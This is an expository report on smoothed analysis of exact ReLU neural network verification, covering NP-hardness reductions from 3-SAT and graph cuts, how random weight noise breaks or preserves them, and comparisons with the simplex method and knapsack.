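# Smoothed analysis of exact ReLU network verification

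## ReLU networks, exact verification and smoothed analysis

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove statements about a trained network, for example that an image classifier keeps its answer when the image changes slightly, or that a controller never issues a command outside a permitted range. A proof covers every input in a region, usually infinitely many, while testing covers only the inputs someone tries. For networks with the common ReLU unit, finding an input that violates such a statement is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

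That kind of hardness comes from worst-case networks, and worst cases are sometimes rare. Smoothed analysis tests whether a problem is hard only in such rare cases by adding a little random noise to the numbers in a worst-case instance and calculating how long the algorithm then takes on average. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, applied this method to verification and proved that it remains hard even with the noise, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms.

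### A network small enough to compute by hand

A ReLU network passes a list of numbers through hidden units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, unit $v$ computes

$$z_v = b_v + \sum_{u} w_{vu}\,y_u, \qquad y_v = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_v) = \max\{0, z_v\},$$

where the $y_u$ are the values that feed into it. ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit". Hidden units can feed further hidden units, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the last ones plus a bias, with no cut-off at zero.

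Take two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

At the input (0.8, 0.3), the first unit receives 0.5 and outputs 0.5. The second receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so the network's output is 0.5. Swapping the inputs gives the same output because this network computes the distance $|x_1 - x_2|$. Its largest value on the square is 1, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1).

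Below the diagonal, where $x_1 > x_2$, only the first unit is active and the network is the linear function $x_1 - x_2$. Above the diagonal, it is $x_2 - x_1$. Every ReLU network is linear once the list of active units (the activation pattern) is fixed. The difficulty is that there can be as many as $2^h$ patterns for $h$ hidden units.

### The verification problem

An instance of the problem consists of a network $g$, a box $X$ that gives each input coordinate an interval, and a threshold $\tau$. The question is whether $g(x) \le \tau$ for every $x$ in $X$. The verdict is "safe" if this holds and "unsafe" if $g(x) > \tau$ for some $x$ in $X$.

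Many verification problems can be written with one output and one threshold. For a classifier, let $g$ be the score of some wrong class minus the score of the right one, let $X$ contain all images within a small distance of a given image at every pixel, and set $\tau = 0$. "Safe" then means that the wrong class never scores higher than the right one on $X$, and one such instance per wrong class covers the whole classifier.

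The two-unit network above is safe for $\tau = 1.2$ and unsafe for $\tau = 0.9$, where (1, 0) is a violating input. The margin is the distance between the network's maximum on the box and the threshold, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. If a change to the weights moves the output by less than the margin at every input, the verdict cannot change. At $\tau = 1$ the network is still safe because the inequality allows equality, but the margin is zero, so any increase in the maximum would make it unsafe.

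A verifier is sound if it never returns a wrong verdict, and complete if it always returns one. An exact verifier is both: it always ends, either with a correct "safe" or with "unsafe" and an input that proves it. (Much of the literature says "complete verifier" for the same thing and takes soundness for granted.)

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. On the unit square $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit outputs at most 1 and the network at most 2. This bound proves safety for $\tau = 2.5$. It cannot decide the case $\tau = 1.2$ because it ignores that the two units can never both output 1, so a verifier that relied on it would have to return "unknown".

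Splitting into cases closes the gap. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the output is $x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2 \ge x_1$, the output is again at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.2, so the network is safe. Two cases suffice here, but a network with $h$ hidden units may need up to $2^h$. The exact verifiers in use, which build on logic solvers, mixed-integer programming or branch and bound, exploit the same piecewise-linear structure but are far better at choosing which cases to skip. They have kept improving in the field's yearly competition, although Soltanalian notes that difficulty varies a great deal between benchmarks.

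### Why "unsafe" is easier to prove than "safe"

A violating input can be checked by running the network once, but its coordinates are real numbers and might need infinitely many decimal places to write down. The usual remedy is to supply the activation pattern instead. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) traces this approach to a general theorem of 1985. With the pattern fixed, the network is linear, and the search for a violating input becomes a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Fast algorithms solve linear programs exactly, and the solution has a manageable number of digits.

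"Safe" is a claim about every point of the box, and no comparable shortcut is known for verifying it. Checking each activation pattern separately could take $2^h$ linear programs, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 hidden units.

Complexity theory describes this asymmetry with the classes NP and coNP. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size, and the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. So "is this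 network unsafe?" belongs to NP and "is this network safe?" to coNP. An exact verifier answers both questions at once, so the choice between them does not affect its running time.

A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it, usually satisfiability. Satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula, such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)", makes every bracket true. If a reduction turns satisfiable formulas into unsafe networks and all other formulas into safe ones, then a fast exact verifier can be used to solve satisfiability quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

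All of this assumes that P ≠ NP, which Basu and Sabin describe as still unsettled in late November 2026, after 55 years. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He lowered it from 97 to 95 in the autumn, after AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96 when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

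The refuted exponential time hypothesis (ETH) held that solving 3-SAT, satisfiability with three literals per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. NP-hardness rules out polynomial time if P ≠ NP, but it should not be taken to mean exponential time. This distinction does not yet matter in practice for anyone running a verifier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store.

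The theorem about noisy networks uses one more complexity class, BPP, because noise introduces randomness into the argument. BPP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability below 1/3 on every instance. Running the algorithm 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the error probability to less than one in a thousand, and more repetitions can make it arbitrarily small. Every problem in P is also in BPP, so P = NP would imply that all of NP is in BPP. Soltanalian's assumption that NP is not contained in BPP is therefore formally slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe both, because they suspect that randomness never gives more than a polynomial speed-up and that BPP = P.

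### Worst case, average case, smoothed

Let $C_A(x)$ be the running time of algorithm $A$ on instance $x$. Worst-case complexity is the maximum over all instances of size $n$:

$$\max_{x \in X_n} C_A(x).$$

Average-case complexity needs a probability distribution $\mu_n$ over those instances and takes the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_n}\,[\,C_A(x)\,].$$

Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, put one inside the other. An adversary picks the worst instance $x$, chance then adds Gaussian noise $g$ to its numbers, and only the noise enters the average:

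$$\max_{x \in X_n} \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\bigl[\,C_A(x + \sigma\|x\|\,g)\,\bigr].$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, which Spielman and Teng measure relative to the magnitude $\|x\|$ of the instance. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the formula becomes the worst case. When $\sigma$ is so large that noise swamps the instance, it becomes an average over random data. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if the formula is bounded by a polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$. The bound allows more time as $\sigma$ shrinks because weaker noise leaves more of the adversary's construction intact.

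Spielman and Teng developed smoothed analysis to explain the performance of the simplex method, George Dantzig's 1947 algorithm for linear programs. The inequalities of a linear program define a polyhedron, and the algorithm moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the objective, until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly linearly with the size of the program. Yet for almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, there is a known family of programs that forces an exponential number of steps. Average-case results from the 1970s and 1980s gave polynomial bounds for programs with random coefficients, but such programs look nothing like those used in practice, for example to schedule flights. These bounds also don't show that the algorithm is fast on programs close to any particular one.

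Smoothed analysis does cover those neighbourhoods. Spielman and Teng proved that, for every base program, a version of the simplex method runs in expected polynomial time after Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the constraints. With $d$ variables and $n$ constraints, their bound grew like $\sigma^{-30} d^{55} n^{86}$. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced it to about $\sigma^{-1/2} d^{11/4} (\log n)^{7/4}$ steps for a variant of the algorithm and showed that the dependence on $\sigma$ is close to optimal. They write that such results are commonly taken to mean that the programs that make the simplex method slow rely on "very brittle small-scale structures" in their data, which noise breaks.

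Until recently, it was unclear how much the noise mattered, because some undiscovered rule for choosing corners might have been fast on every program without it. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI settled the question on 24 November 2026 by disproving the conjecture that a path of polynomially many edges always connects any two corners. No simplex method that keeps to the corners can therefore be polynomial in the worst case, whatever its rule, and *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) concludes that perturbation now provably speeds the method up. The counterexamples are extreme, and by Huiberts's account the smallest has dimension $10^{10^{19}}$.

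Linear programming has been solvable in polynomial time since 1979 by algorithms other than the simplex method, so the bad instances for simplex reflected a weakness of that method. Exact verification of ReLU networks, by contrast, is NP-hard, so the difficulty belongs to the problem itself. A smoothed guarantee would therefore be much more valuable for verification, and a proof that none exists has to cover every exact verifier, including those not yet written.

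### The hope that noise would help

Carrying the definition over to verification is straightforward. An adversary chooses an instance $(g, X, \tau)$, whose network is the base network. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then shifts each weight and bias, while the box and the threshold stay put. A verifier $A$ runs in smoothed polynomial time if

$$\max_{(g,X,\tau)} \mathbb{E}_{Z}\,\bigl[\,T_A(g_{\theta + \sigma Z},\, X,\, \tau)\,\bigr]$$

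is at most polynomial in the size of the instance and in $1/\sigma$. Here $\theta$ lists the weights and biases of the base network, $Z$ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and $T_A$ is the running time. (Size includes the number of digits in the weights.) The verifier sees only the noisy network and has to be right about that one every time. It may be slow on a few unlucky draws of the noise, provided the average stays low, but it has to manage this for every base network the adversary could choose.

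Soltanalian considers whether hard instances might depend on exact algebraic alignments between weights, or on units that sit exactly at the point of switching on. This was plausible because hardness proofs build networks by hand, with weights such as 1, −1 and 1/2, and there is no particular reason for training to produce exact coincidences. If noise removed the hard cases, the NP-hardness of verification would matter about as little in practice as the simplex method's exponential worst-case examples.

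The two-unit network contains a coincidence of this sort. Its two hidden units have exactly opposite weights, so both switch on the diagonal. Suppose noise turns the first unit into $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.02x_1 - 0.97x_2)$ and the second into $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.99x_2 - 1.01x_1 + 0.01)$ and, for simplicity, leaves the output weights unchanged. The units now switch on different lines, with a thin strip between them where both are active. However, the maximum on the square rises only from 1 to 1.02, at the corner (1, 0). The verdict is still "safe" for $\tau = 1.2$, but it flips to "unsafe" for $\tau = 1$, where the margin was zero. Noise can destroy every exact alignment in a network without changing the verdict, if the margin is wide enough. The hope therefore depends on whether a network can be hard to verify and also have a wide margin.

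### Two neighbouring subjects

Randomised smoothing, despite its similar name, is a certification method that adds noise to the input. To classify an image, the user makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. If one class wins by a clear majority, a short calculation gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter the vote. This guarantee applies to the voting procedure rather than to the bare network, and it holds only with high probability because the user estimates the vote from a sample. Smoothed analysis instead adds noise to the weights, and uses it only to measure how long an exact verifier takes.

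Weight changes chosen by an adversary, for instance by flipping bits in the memory that stores the network, are a separate subject from random weight noise. In smoothed analysis, the adversary picks the instance before the noise is drawn, so the adversary can't control the noise. Wurm describes random weight noise as applied once to the instance, after which the verifier still has to answer a question about all inputs to one given network. If the question is instead whether any weights within a permitted range make the network unsafe, the weights become unknowns alongside the inputs, and the problem moves into a class thought to be harder than NP.

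## How exact verification is proved NP-hard, and which proofs noise breaks

Every proof that exact verification is NP-hard builds a family of networks whose verification results encode the answers to another hard problem. Such a proof applies to smoothed running time only if those results stay the same when noise is added to the networks. Otherwise, a verifier could be fast on the noisy networks without solving any hard problem. The best-known reduction, from 3-SAT, does not meet this condition in its published form, and neither does a more recent one from graph cuts.

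The literature usually states exact verification as a reachability problem. Given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, the task is to decide whether some input that satisfies the input constraints produces an output that satisfies the output constraints. If the output constraints describe forbidden outputs, a yes answer means the network is unsafe. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a solver for this problem and tried it on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Their appendix argues that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out mistakes in both the proof of membership in NP and the proof of NP-hardness. They saw no reason to doubt the theorem, and they repaired both proofs.

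### A certificate for "unsafe"

Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate to show that the problem is in NP. A certificate's length must be polynomial in the size of the instance, but their argument does not limit how many digits that input needs.

Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead, with one bit per ReLU. Each bit turns its unit into linear constraints:

$$\text{bit } 1:\; z_v \ge 0,\; y_v = z_v \qquad\qquad \text{bit } 0:\; z_v \le 0,\; y_v = 0.$$

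Together with the constraints on inputs and outputs, these form a linear program, and any solution includes a violating input. Conversely, if a violating input exists, the pattern it produces in the network gives a feasible program. Either bit is valid for a unit that receives exactly zero.

Take the two-unit network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ on the unit square, with $\tau = 0.9$. The pattern (1, 0) leads to the program

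$$\text{maximise } x_1 - x_2 \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1,\;\; x_1 - x_2 \ge 0,\;\; x_2 - x_1 \le 0.$$

Its maximum is 1, so this pattern certifies "unsafe". The pattern (1, 1) forces $x_1 = x_2$ and gives a maximum of 0, so it certifies nothing. A linear program can't contain the strict inequality $g(x) > \tau$ as a constraint, so we maximise the output and then compare the maximum with $\tau$.

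The repair also justifies the original certificate. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of Sälzer and Lange's paper (2022), uses the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. Every unsafe network therefore has a violating input short enough to serve as a certificate. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves membership in NP for a related problem by guessing a short rational input in this way.

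Unlike the input, the activation pattern gives a polynomial-time algorithm when the number of ReLUs is fixed. The number of patterns is then fixed too, so all of them can be tried. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the guessing in this problem concerns the ReLUs rather than the real-valued inputs.

### Turning a formula into a network

For NP-hardness, Katz and colleagues reduced 3-SAT to reachability. Each variable of the formula becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small sub-networks called gadgets then imitate the logical operations:

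$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{NOT}(x) &= 1 - x,\\
\mathrm{OR}(q_1, q_2, q_3) &= 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),\\
\mathrm{AND}(y_1, \dots, y_m) &= y_1 + \dots + y_m.
\end{aligned}$$

The OR gadget outputs 0 if all three literals are 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, so the gadget outputs exactly 1. The AND gadget adds the $m$ clause outputs. Its output $y$ equals $m$ when every clause is true and is smaller otherwise, so the output constraint is $y = m$.

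Sälzer and Lange illustrate the construction with a formula of three clauses, "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)". If a is true and the other variables are false, each OR gadget outputs 1 and $y = 3$. If only b is true, the last clause is false and $y = 2$.

All this assumes the inputs are 0 or 1, but the network also accepts fractions. If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, negated or not, so each OR gadget receives a total of 3/2 and outputs 1. Then $y = m$ for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one. Linear constraints on the inputs can't prevent this because any set they describe that contains 0 and 1 also contains every value in between.

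Katz and colleagues therefore attached a further gadget to each input, which computes

$$\max(0,\, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$$

for some very small $\varepsilon$, and they required its output to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They believed that for $x$ between 0 and 1 this holds only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or of 1. Sälzer and Lange tried $x = 2\varepsilon$. The first term is $\max(0, -\varepsilon) = 0$ and the second is $\max(0, 3\varepsilon - 1)$, which is also 0 for small $\varepsilon$. The output is 0, which is in the permitted range, although $x$ is not within $\varepsilon$ of either end. In fact every $x$ between 0 and 1 meets the requirement, so the gadget excludes nothing. The input with 1/2 everywhere then satisfies the whole specification, and the reduction as printed turns every formula into a "yes" instance.

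The repaired gadget computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac12 - x\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac12 = \left|x - \tfrac12\right| - \tfrac12.$$

This is −1/2 at $x = 1/2$, negative everywhere between 0 and 1, and positive outside that interval. It is zero only at 0 and 1. With the constraints $z_i = 0$ for every variable and $y = m$, the reduction is correct, even without a box around the inputs. (Katz and colleagues repaired their gadget in a different way in a later journal version, which left the problem with the certificate in place.)

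Some of these gadgets contain hidden units without the cut-off at zero. To obtain a pure ReLU network, Sälzer and Lange replace each such unit with two ReLUs, using the identity $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses the same identity in an example that computes the larger of two numbers as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$.

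They also compress the construction into one hidden layer and one output. For inputs between 0 and 1, the compressed network computes

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{C} \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - (\text{sum of the three literals in } C)\bigr),$$

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs and $C$ runs over the clauses. The first sum is at most $n/2$ and reaches $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1. The second subtracts a penalty for each false clause. So $y = n/2$ is reachable exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

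Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for networks whose weights and biases all come from a set $\{-c, 0, d\}$, for any positive rational numbers $c$ and $d$, so the hardness does not depend on special weights such as 1/2 and 1. But the coincidences remain, because each network still repeats the same values exactly from one unit to the next, and the specification still requires the output to equal exactly $m d^2 c^4$.

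### Graph cuts in a single layer

In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) start instead from a problem they call Positive Cut, and need no Boolean gadget. The problem is to decide whether the nodes of a graph with positive or negative integer edge weights can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

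The negative weights make this hard. Froese and colleagues prove NP-hardness by reducing from Densest Cut, a known NP-hard problem. It asks whether a graph's nodes can be split into two groups so that edges join more than a fraction $a/b$ of the pairs with one node in each group. They give each pair joined by an edge the weight $(b-a)b$ and every other pair the weight $-ab$. The total weight of a cut is then $b^2$ times the number of edges cut, minus $ab$ times the number of pairs separated. This is positive exactly when the fraction of separated pairs joined by edges exceeds $a/b$.

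The network has one input per node and two hidden units per edge:

$$g(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\bigr) = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

The two-unit network $|x_1 - x_2|$ is the case of a single edge with weight 1. If the inputs are 1 for the nodes in one group and 0 for the rest, each edge between the groups adds its weight and every other edge adds 0, so the output is the weight of the cut.

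Consider three nodes with $w_{12} = 2$ and $w_{23} = -3$, and let $w_{13}$ be either −1 or −3. There are three ways to divide the nodes:

| Node on its own | Edges cut | Weight if $w_{13} = -1$ | Weight if $w_{13} = -3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 and 1–3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1–2 and 2–3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1–3 and 2–3 | −4 | −6 |

With $w_{13} = -1$, separating node 1 gives a positive cut, and the network outputs 1 at (1, 0, 0). With $w_{13} = -3$, there is no positive cut.

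Allowing fractional inputs does not change whether a positive output exists, because every output is a weighted sum of cut weights. At (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) with $w_{13} = -1$, the network outputs $2 \times 0.5 - 0.7 - 3 \times 0.2 = -0.3$. A threshold between 0.2 and 0.4 separates nodes 1 and 2 from node 3, which is the cut of weight −4. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 separates node 1 from the other two, which is the cut of weight 1. Multiplying each cut weight by the length of its interval and adding the results gives the same output, $0.2 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times 1 = -0.3$. Since the lengths are never negative, a positive output requires at least one positive cut. So $g(x) > 0$ for some $x$ exactly when the graph has a positive cut.

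Halving all the inputs halves the output, so if the network is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues can choose biases that move the origin into any input region with an interior and set the threshold to any value. Verification is therefore NP-hard for every such region, whatever its shape. They credit Kulmburg and Althoff with an earlier proof, stated in geometric terms in 2021, and present their own as more direct.

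### Adding noise to the 3-SAT network

The noise calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited. They add independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias and leave the specification unchanged.

In the repaired 3-SAT network, the constraint $z_i = 0$ restricts each input to two values. Small noise shifts those values but does not add others. For example, a gadget perturbed to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.51 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.49) - 0.5$ is zero at 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0 and 1. With $n$ variables, $2^n$ candidate inputs remain, and the specification is reachable only if $y = m$ at one of them.

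But $y$ includes the bias of the AND gadget, which was zero and is now a random number independent of all the rest. If it comes out as 0.003, a satisfying assignment that used to give $y = 3$ may now give 3.003. Once all the other noise is fixed, at most $2^n$ values of this one bias would produce the required $y$, and a continuous random variable hits a finite set of values with probability zero. So for every formula, satisfiable or not, the noisy specification is unreachable with probability one. A program that answered "safe" without looking at the network would almost surely be right. (Rounding the noise to a finite grid, as Soltanalian does, makes exact hits possible again, so this statement holds only for continuous noise.)

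In the compressed network with one hidden layer, the inputs can vary over the whole box and the output varies continuously, so the value $n/2$ is reachable whenever the maximum output is at least $n/2$. For a satisfiable formula, the maximum is exactly $n/2$, so an output bias of −0.001, with everything else unchanged, makes that value unreachable.

This weakness lies in the specification, not the network. Suppose that each clause contains three different variables and that the formula is unsatisfiable. Take any input $x$ in the box, round it to the nearest assignment of 0s and 1s, and let $\delta_i$ be the distance that $x_i$ moves. The rounded assignment makes some clause false. At $x$, each literal in that clause equals the distance $\delta_i$ for its variable, so the penalty for the clause is at least 1 minus the sum of these three distances. The first sum in $y$ falls short of $n/2$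 by the sum of all the distances, so the two losses together are at least 1. The maximum of $y$ is therefore $n/2$ for satisfiable formulas and at most $n/2 - 1$ for the others. Asking whether $y$ exceeds $n/2 - 1/2$ gives the same answers as before, with a margin of at least 1/2 on both sides. Wurm constructs a similar network whose maximum is $m$ for a satisfiable formula and at most $m - 1$ otherwise.

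### Adding noise to the cut network

In the cut network, noise can turn a "no" into a "yes" because the margin is zero when the graph has no positive cut. When all the inputs are equal, every difference $x_i - x_j$ is zero, so the output is zero whatever the graph's weights. If the graph has no positive cut, the network's maximum is therefore exactly 0, which is also the threshold.

Changing one coefficient in the network for the three-node graph with $w_{13} = -3$ can turn $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.01x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (1, 1, 1), this unit now outputs 0.01 and the other five still output 0. The edge has weight 2, so the network outputs 0.02, which is above the threshold. The verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe" although the graph still has no positive cut.

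Weaker noise still produces wrong "unsafe" verdicts. At the corner (0, 0, 0), each hidden unit receives only its bias, which was zero before the noise. If all six hidden biases become negative and the output bias becomes positive, the network outputs a positive number. The chance of a wrong "unsafe" is therefore at least $1/2^7 = 1/128$, however small $\sigma$ is. The true chance is higher, since many other draws also produce a positive output. The graph with $w_{13} = -1$ nearly always stays "unsafe" under weak noise because its output at (1, 0, 0) was 1 before the noise. An "unsafe" verdict on the noisy network can therefore come from either graph.

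Here too, a different threshold restores the margin, provided the inputs stay in the unit box. On that box, the maximum of the network is the weight of the heaviest cut, or 0 if no cut is positive. The weights are whole numbers, so the maximum is either exactly 0 or at least 1. Setting $\tau = 1/2$ separates the two cases with a margin of at least 1/2, so the error of 0.02 no longer matters. But if the inputs can be any real numbers, the new threshold does not help, because the same faulty unit makes the network output 2 at (100, 100, 100).

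### How wide the margin has to be

NP-hardness alone does not settle whether exact verification remains hard under random noise. A reduction only has to put the maximum on the correct side of the threshold, and it remains valid even if the maximum equals the threshold.

A fixed margin of 1/2 tolerates some noise, but larger networks have more parameters, and an error in any of them can move the output. If each contributes an error of around $\sigma$, the total can reach about $\sigma$ times the number of parameters. Soltanalian measured this effect on networks made of separate blocks, only one of which contained a logical contradiction, so that the margin stayed at 1/6 as the network grew. He recorded the noise level at which a simple upper bound on the total error guaranteed the verdict in half of the random draws. That level fell from about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ for one block to $8.5 \times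 10^{-6}$ for 128 blocks, nearly in inverse proportion to network size. Actual verdicts may survive stronger noise, because errors can partly cancel and the bound does not account for this.

Unless NP is contained in BPP, a fixed margin rules out a verifier that runs in expected time polynomial in the size of the network and in $1/\sigma$ at every noise level. If such a verifier existed, we could set $\sigma$ to a small constant divided by the number of parameters. For the compressed 3-SAT network with its new threshold, the noise would usually leave the verdict unchanged, and $1/\sigma$ would be polynomial in the size of the network. The verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time with a small probability of error. A fixed margin does not settle whether verification becomes easy at a constant noise level, say $\sigma = 0.001$, where the total error in a large enough network can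 exceed 1/2.

For a hardness proof to cover constant noise, its margin must grow at least as fast as the total error as the network grows. A growing margin alone is not enough, because an error in an early layer of a deep network can grow on its way to the output. This matters for proofs that use depth so that they need very few inputs, such as those in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), the latter with a gap that grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian uses one hidden layer and starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment, so the margin and the total error both grow in proportion to the number of clauses. The cut network with all weights equal to 1, which encodes MAX-CUT, can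 also give this kind of margin.

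## Where random noise makes hard problems easy and where it does not

Some NP-hard problems become easy on average when a little random noise is added to their numbers, while others stay hard. In one large family of problems, the ones that become easy are exactly those that are hard only when their numbers have many digits.

### Knapsack, where noise helps

In the knapsack problem, each of $n$ items has a weight and a value, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a capacity. The problem is NP-hard, but if the values are whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it in time polynomial in $n$ and the largest value. This is fast for values up to 1,000 but impractical for values with 60 digits, even though 60 digits add little to the length of the input. Such an algorithm runs in pseudopolynomial time, meaning time polynomial in the size of the instance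 and in the magnitude of its numbers.

In a binary optimisation problem such as knapsack, each item is either in or out, and the task is to maximise the total value of the chosen items over a set of feasible solutions. In other problems of this kind, the feasible solutions can be routes through a network or round trips between cities. The noise changes the values but not the set of feasible solutions. In *Typical Properties of Winners and Losers in Discrete Optimization*, Beier and Vöcking proved that a binary optimisation problem has polynomial smoothed complexity if and only if a possibly randomised algorithm can solve it in pseudopolynomial time.

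Roughgarden (2017), in *Smoothed Complexity and Pseudopolynomial-Time Algorithms*, gives a short proof for noisy values. It begins with the winner gap, the difference in total value between the best solution and the second best:

$$\Pr[\text{winner gap} \le \varepsilon] \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon n}{\sigma}.$$

The proof considers one item at a time, with the values of all the others held fixed. The best solution without the item has a fixed total $V$. The best solution with it has total $U + v$, where $v$ is the item's noisy value and $U$ is fixed, because $v$ adds the same amount to every solution that contains the item. The two totals come within $\varepsilon$ of each other only if $v$ lands in an interval of length $2\varepsilon$ around $V - U$. Gaussian noise has a density below $1/\sigma$ everywhere, so this happens with probability at most $2\varepsilon/\sigma$. The best and second-best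 solutions differ in at least one item, so a small winner gap requires such a near-tie for at least one of the $n$ items. Adding up the near-tie probabilities for all $n$ items gives the bound.

With 100 items there can be about $10^{30}$ solutions, and if the values lie between 0 and 1, nearly all the totals fall between 0 and about 100. Most solutions therefore have totals extremely close to those of other solutions. But at $\sigma = 0.01$, the best total differs from the second best by more than a millionth with probability at least 98 per cent.

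With a lead of that size, a few digits of each value are enough to find the winner. The algorithm cuts every value off after $b$ binary digits and runs the pseudopolynomial method on the shortened numbers. It then checks whether the solution is also optimal for the full numbers. The worst case for that solution is that the unread digits are all 0 for the items it contains and all 1 for the rest. So the algorithm adds $2^{-b}$ to the value of every item outside the solution and solves the problem again. If the same solution wins, it is optimal whatever the unread digits are. Otherwise the algorithm reads one more digit of each value and starts over.

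Suppose only one of two items fits, and their values are 0.634 and 0.581. The algorithm first compares them to one decimal digit, as 0.6 and 0.5. Raising the smaller value by 0.1 produces a tie, so the algorithm reads another digit and compares 0.63 with 0.58. Raising 0.58 to 0.59 still leaves it below 0.63, so the algorithm stops. Like an exact verifier, it never returns a wrong answer, and the noise affects only its running time. For 100 items and $\sigma = 0.01$, 29 binary digits suffice with probability above 99 per cent. In general, the number of digits grows like $\log(n/\sigma)$, so the shortened numbers stay polynomial in $n$ and $1/\sigma$.

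Noise in the weights calls for a different argument, because rounding the weights can make an overweight solution look feasible. Exponentially many solutions may lie very close to the capacity, so rounding is bound to make some of them look feasible. Beier and Vöcking observe that the only overweight solutions that matter are the losers, which are more valuable than the winner. They prove that even the lightest loser usually exceeds the capacity by at least a polynomially small amount. This result requires the noise in the weights to be independent of the values. If each item's value equals its weight, the gaps can be exponentially small.

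When the noise is unlucky, the algorithm has to read many digits. Each extra digit roughly halves the chance that it is still running, but can more than double the time the next round takes, so the average running time might not be polynomial. Beier and Vöcking therefore used a weaker definition, which limits how often long runs occur. Bläser and Manthey (2012) give a general reason for such definitions in *Smoothed Complexity Theory*: a polynomial average running time may not stay polynomial after a quadratic slowdown. For example, an algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps with probability $2^{-n}$ and is otherwise fast has a small average running time, but squaring the time of every run makes the average exponential.

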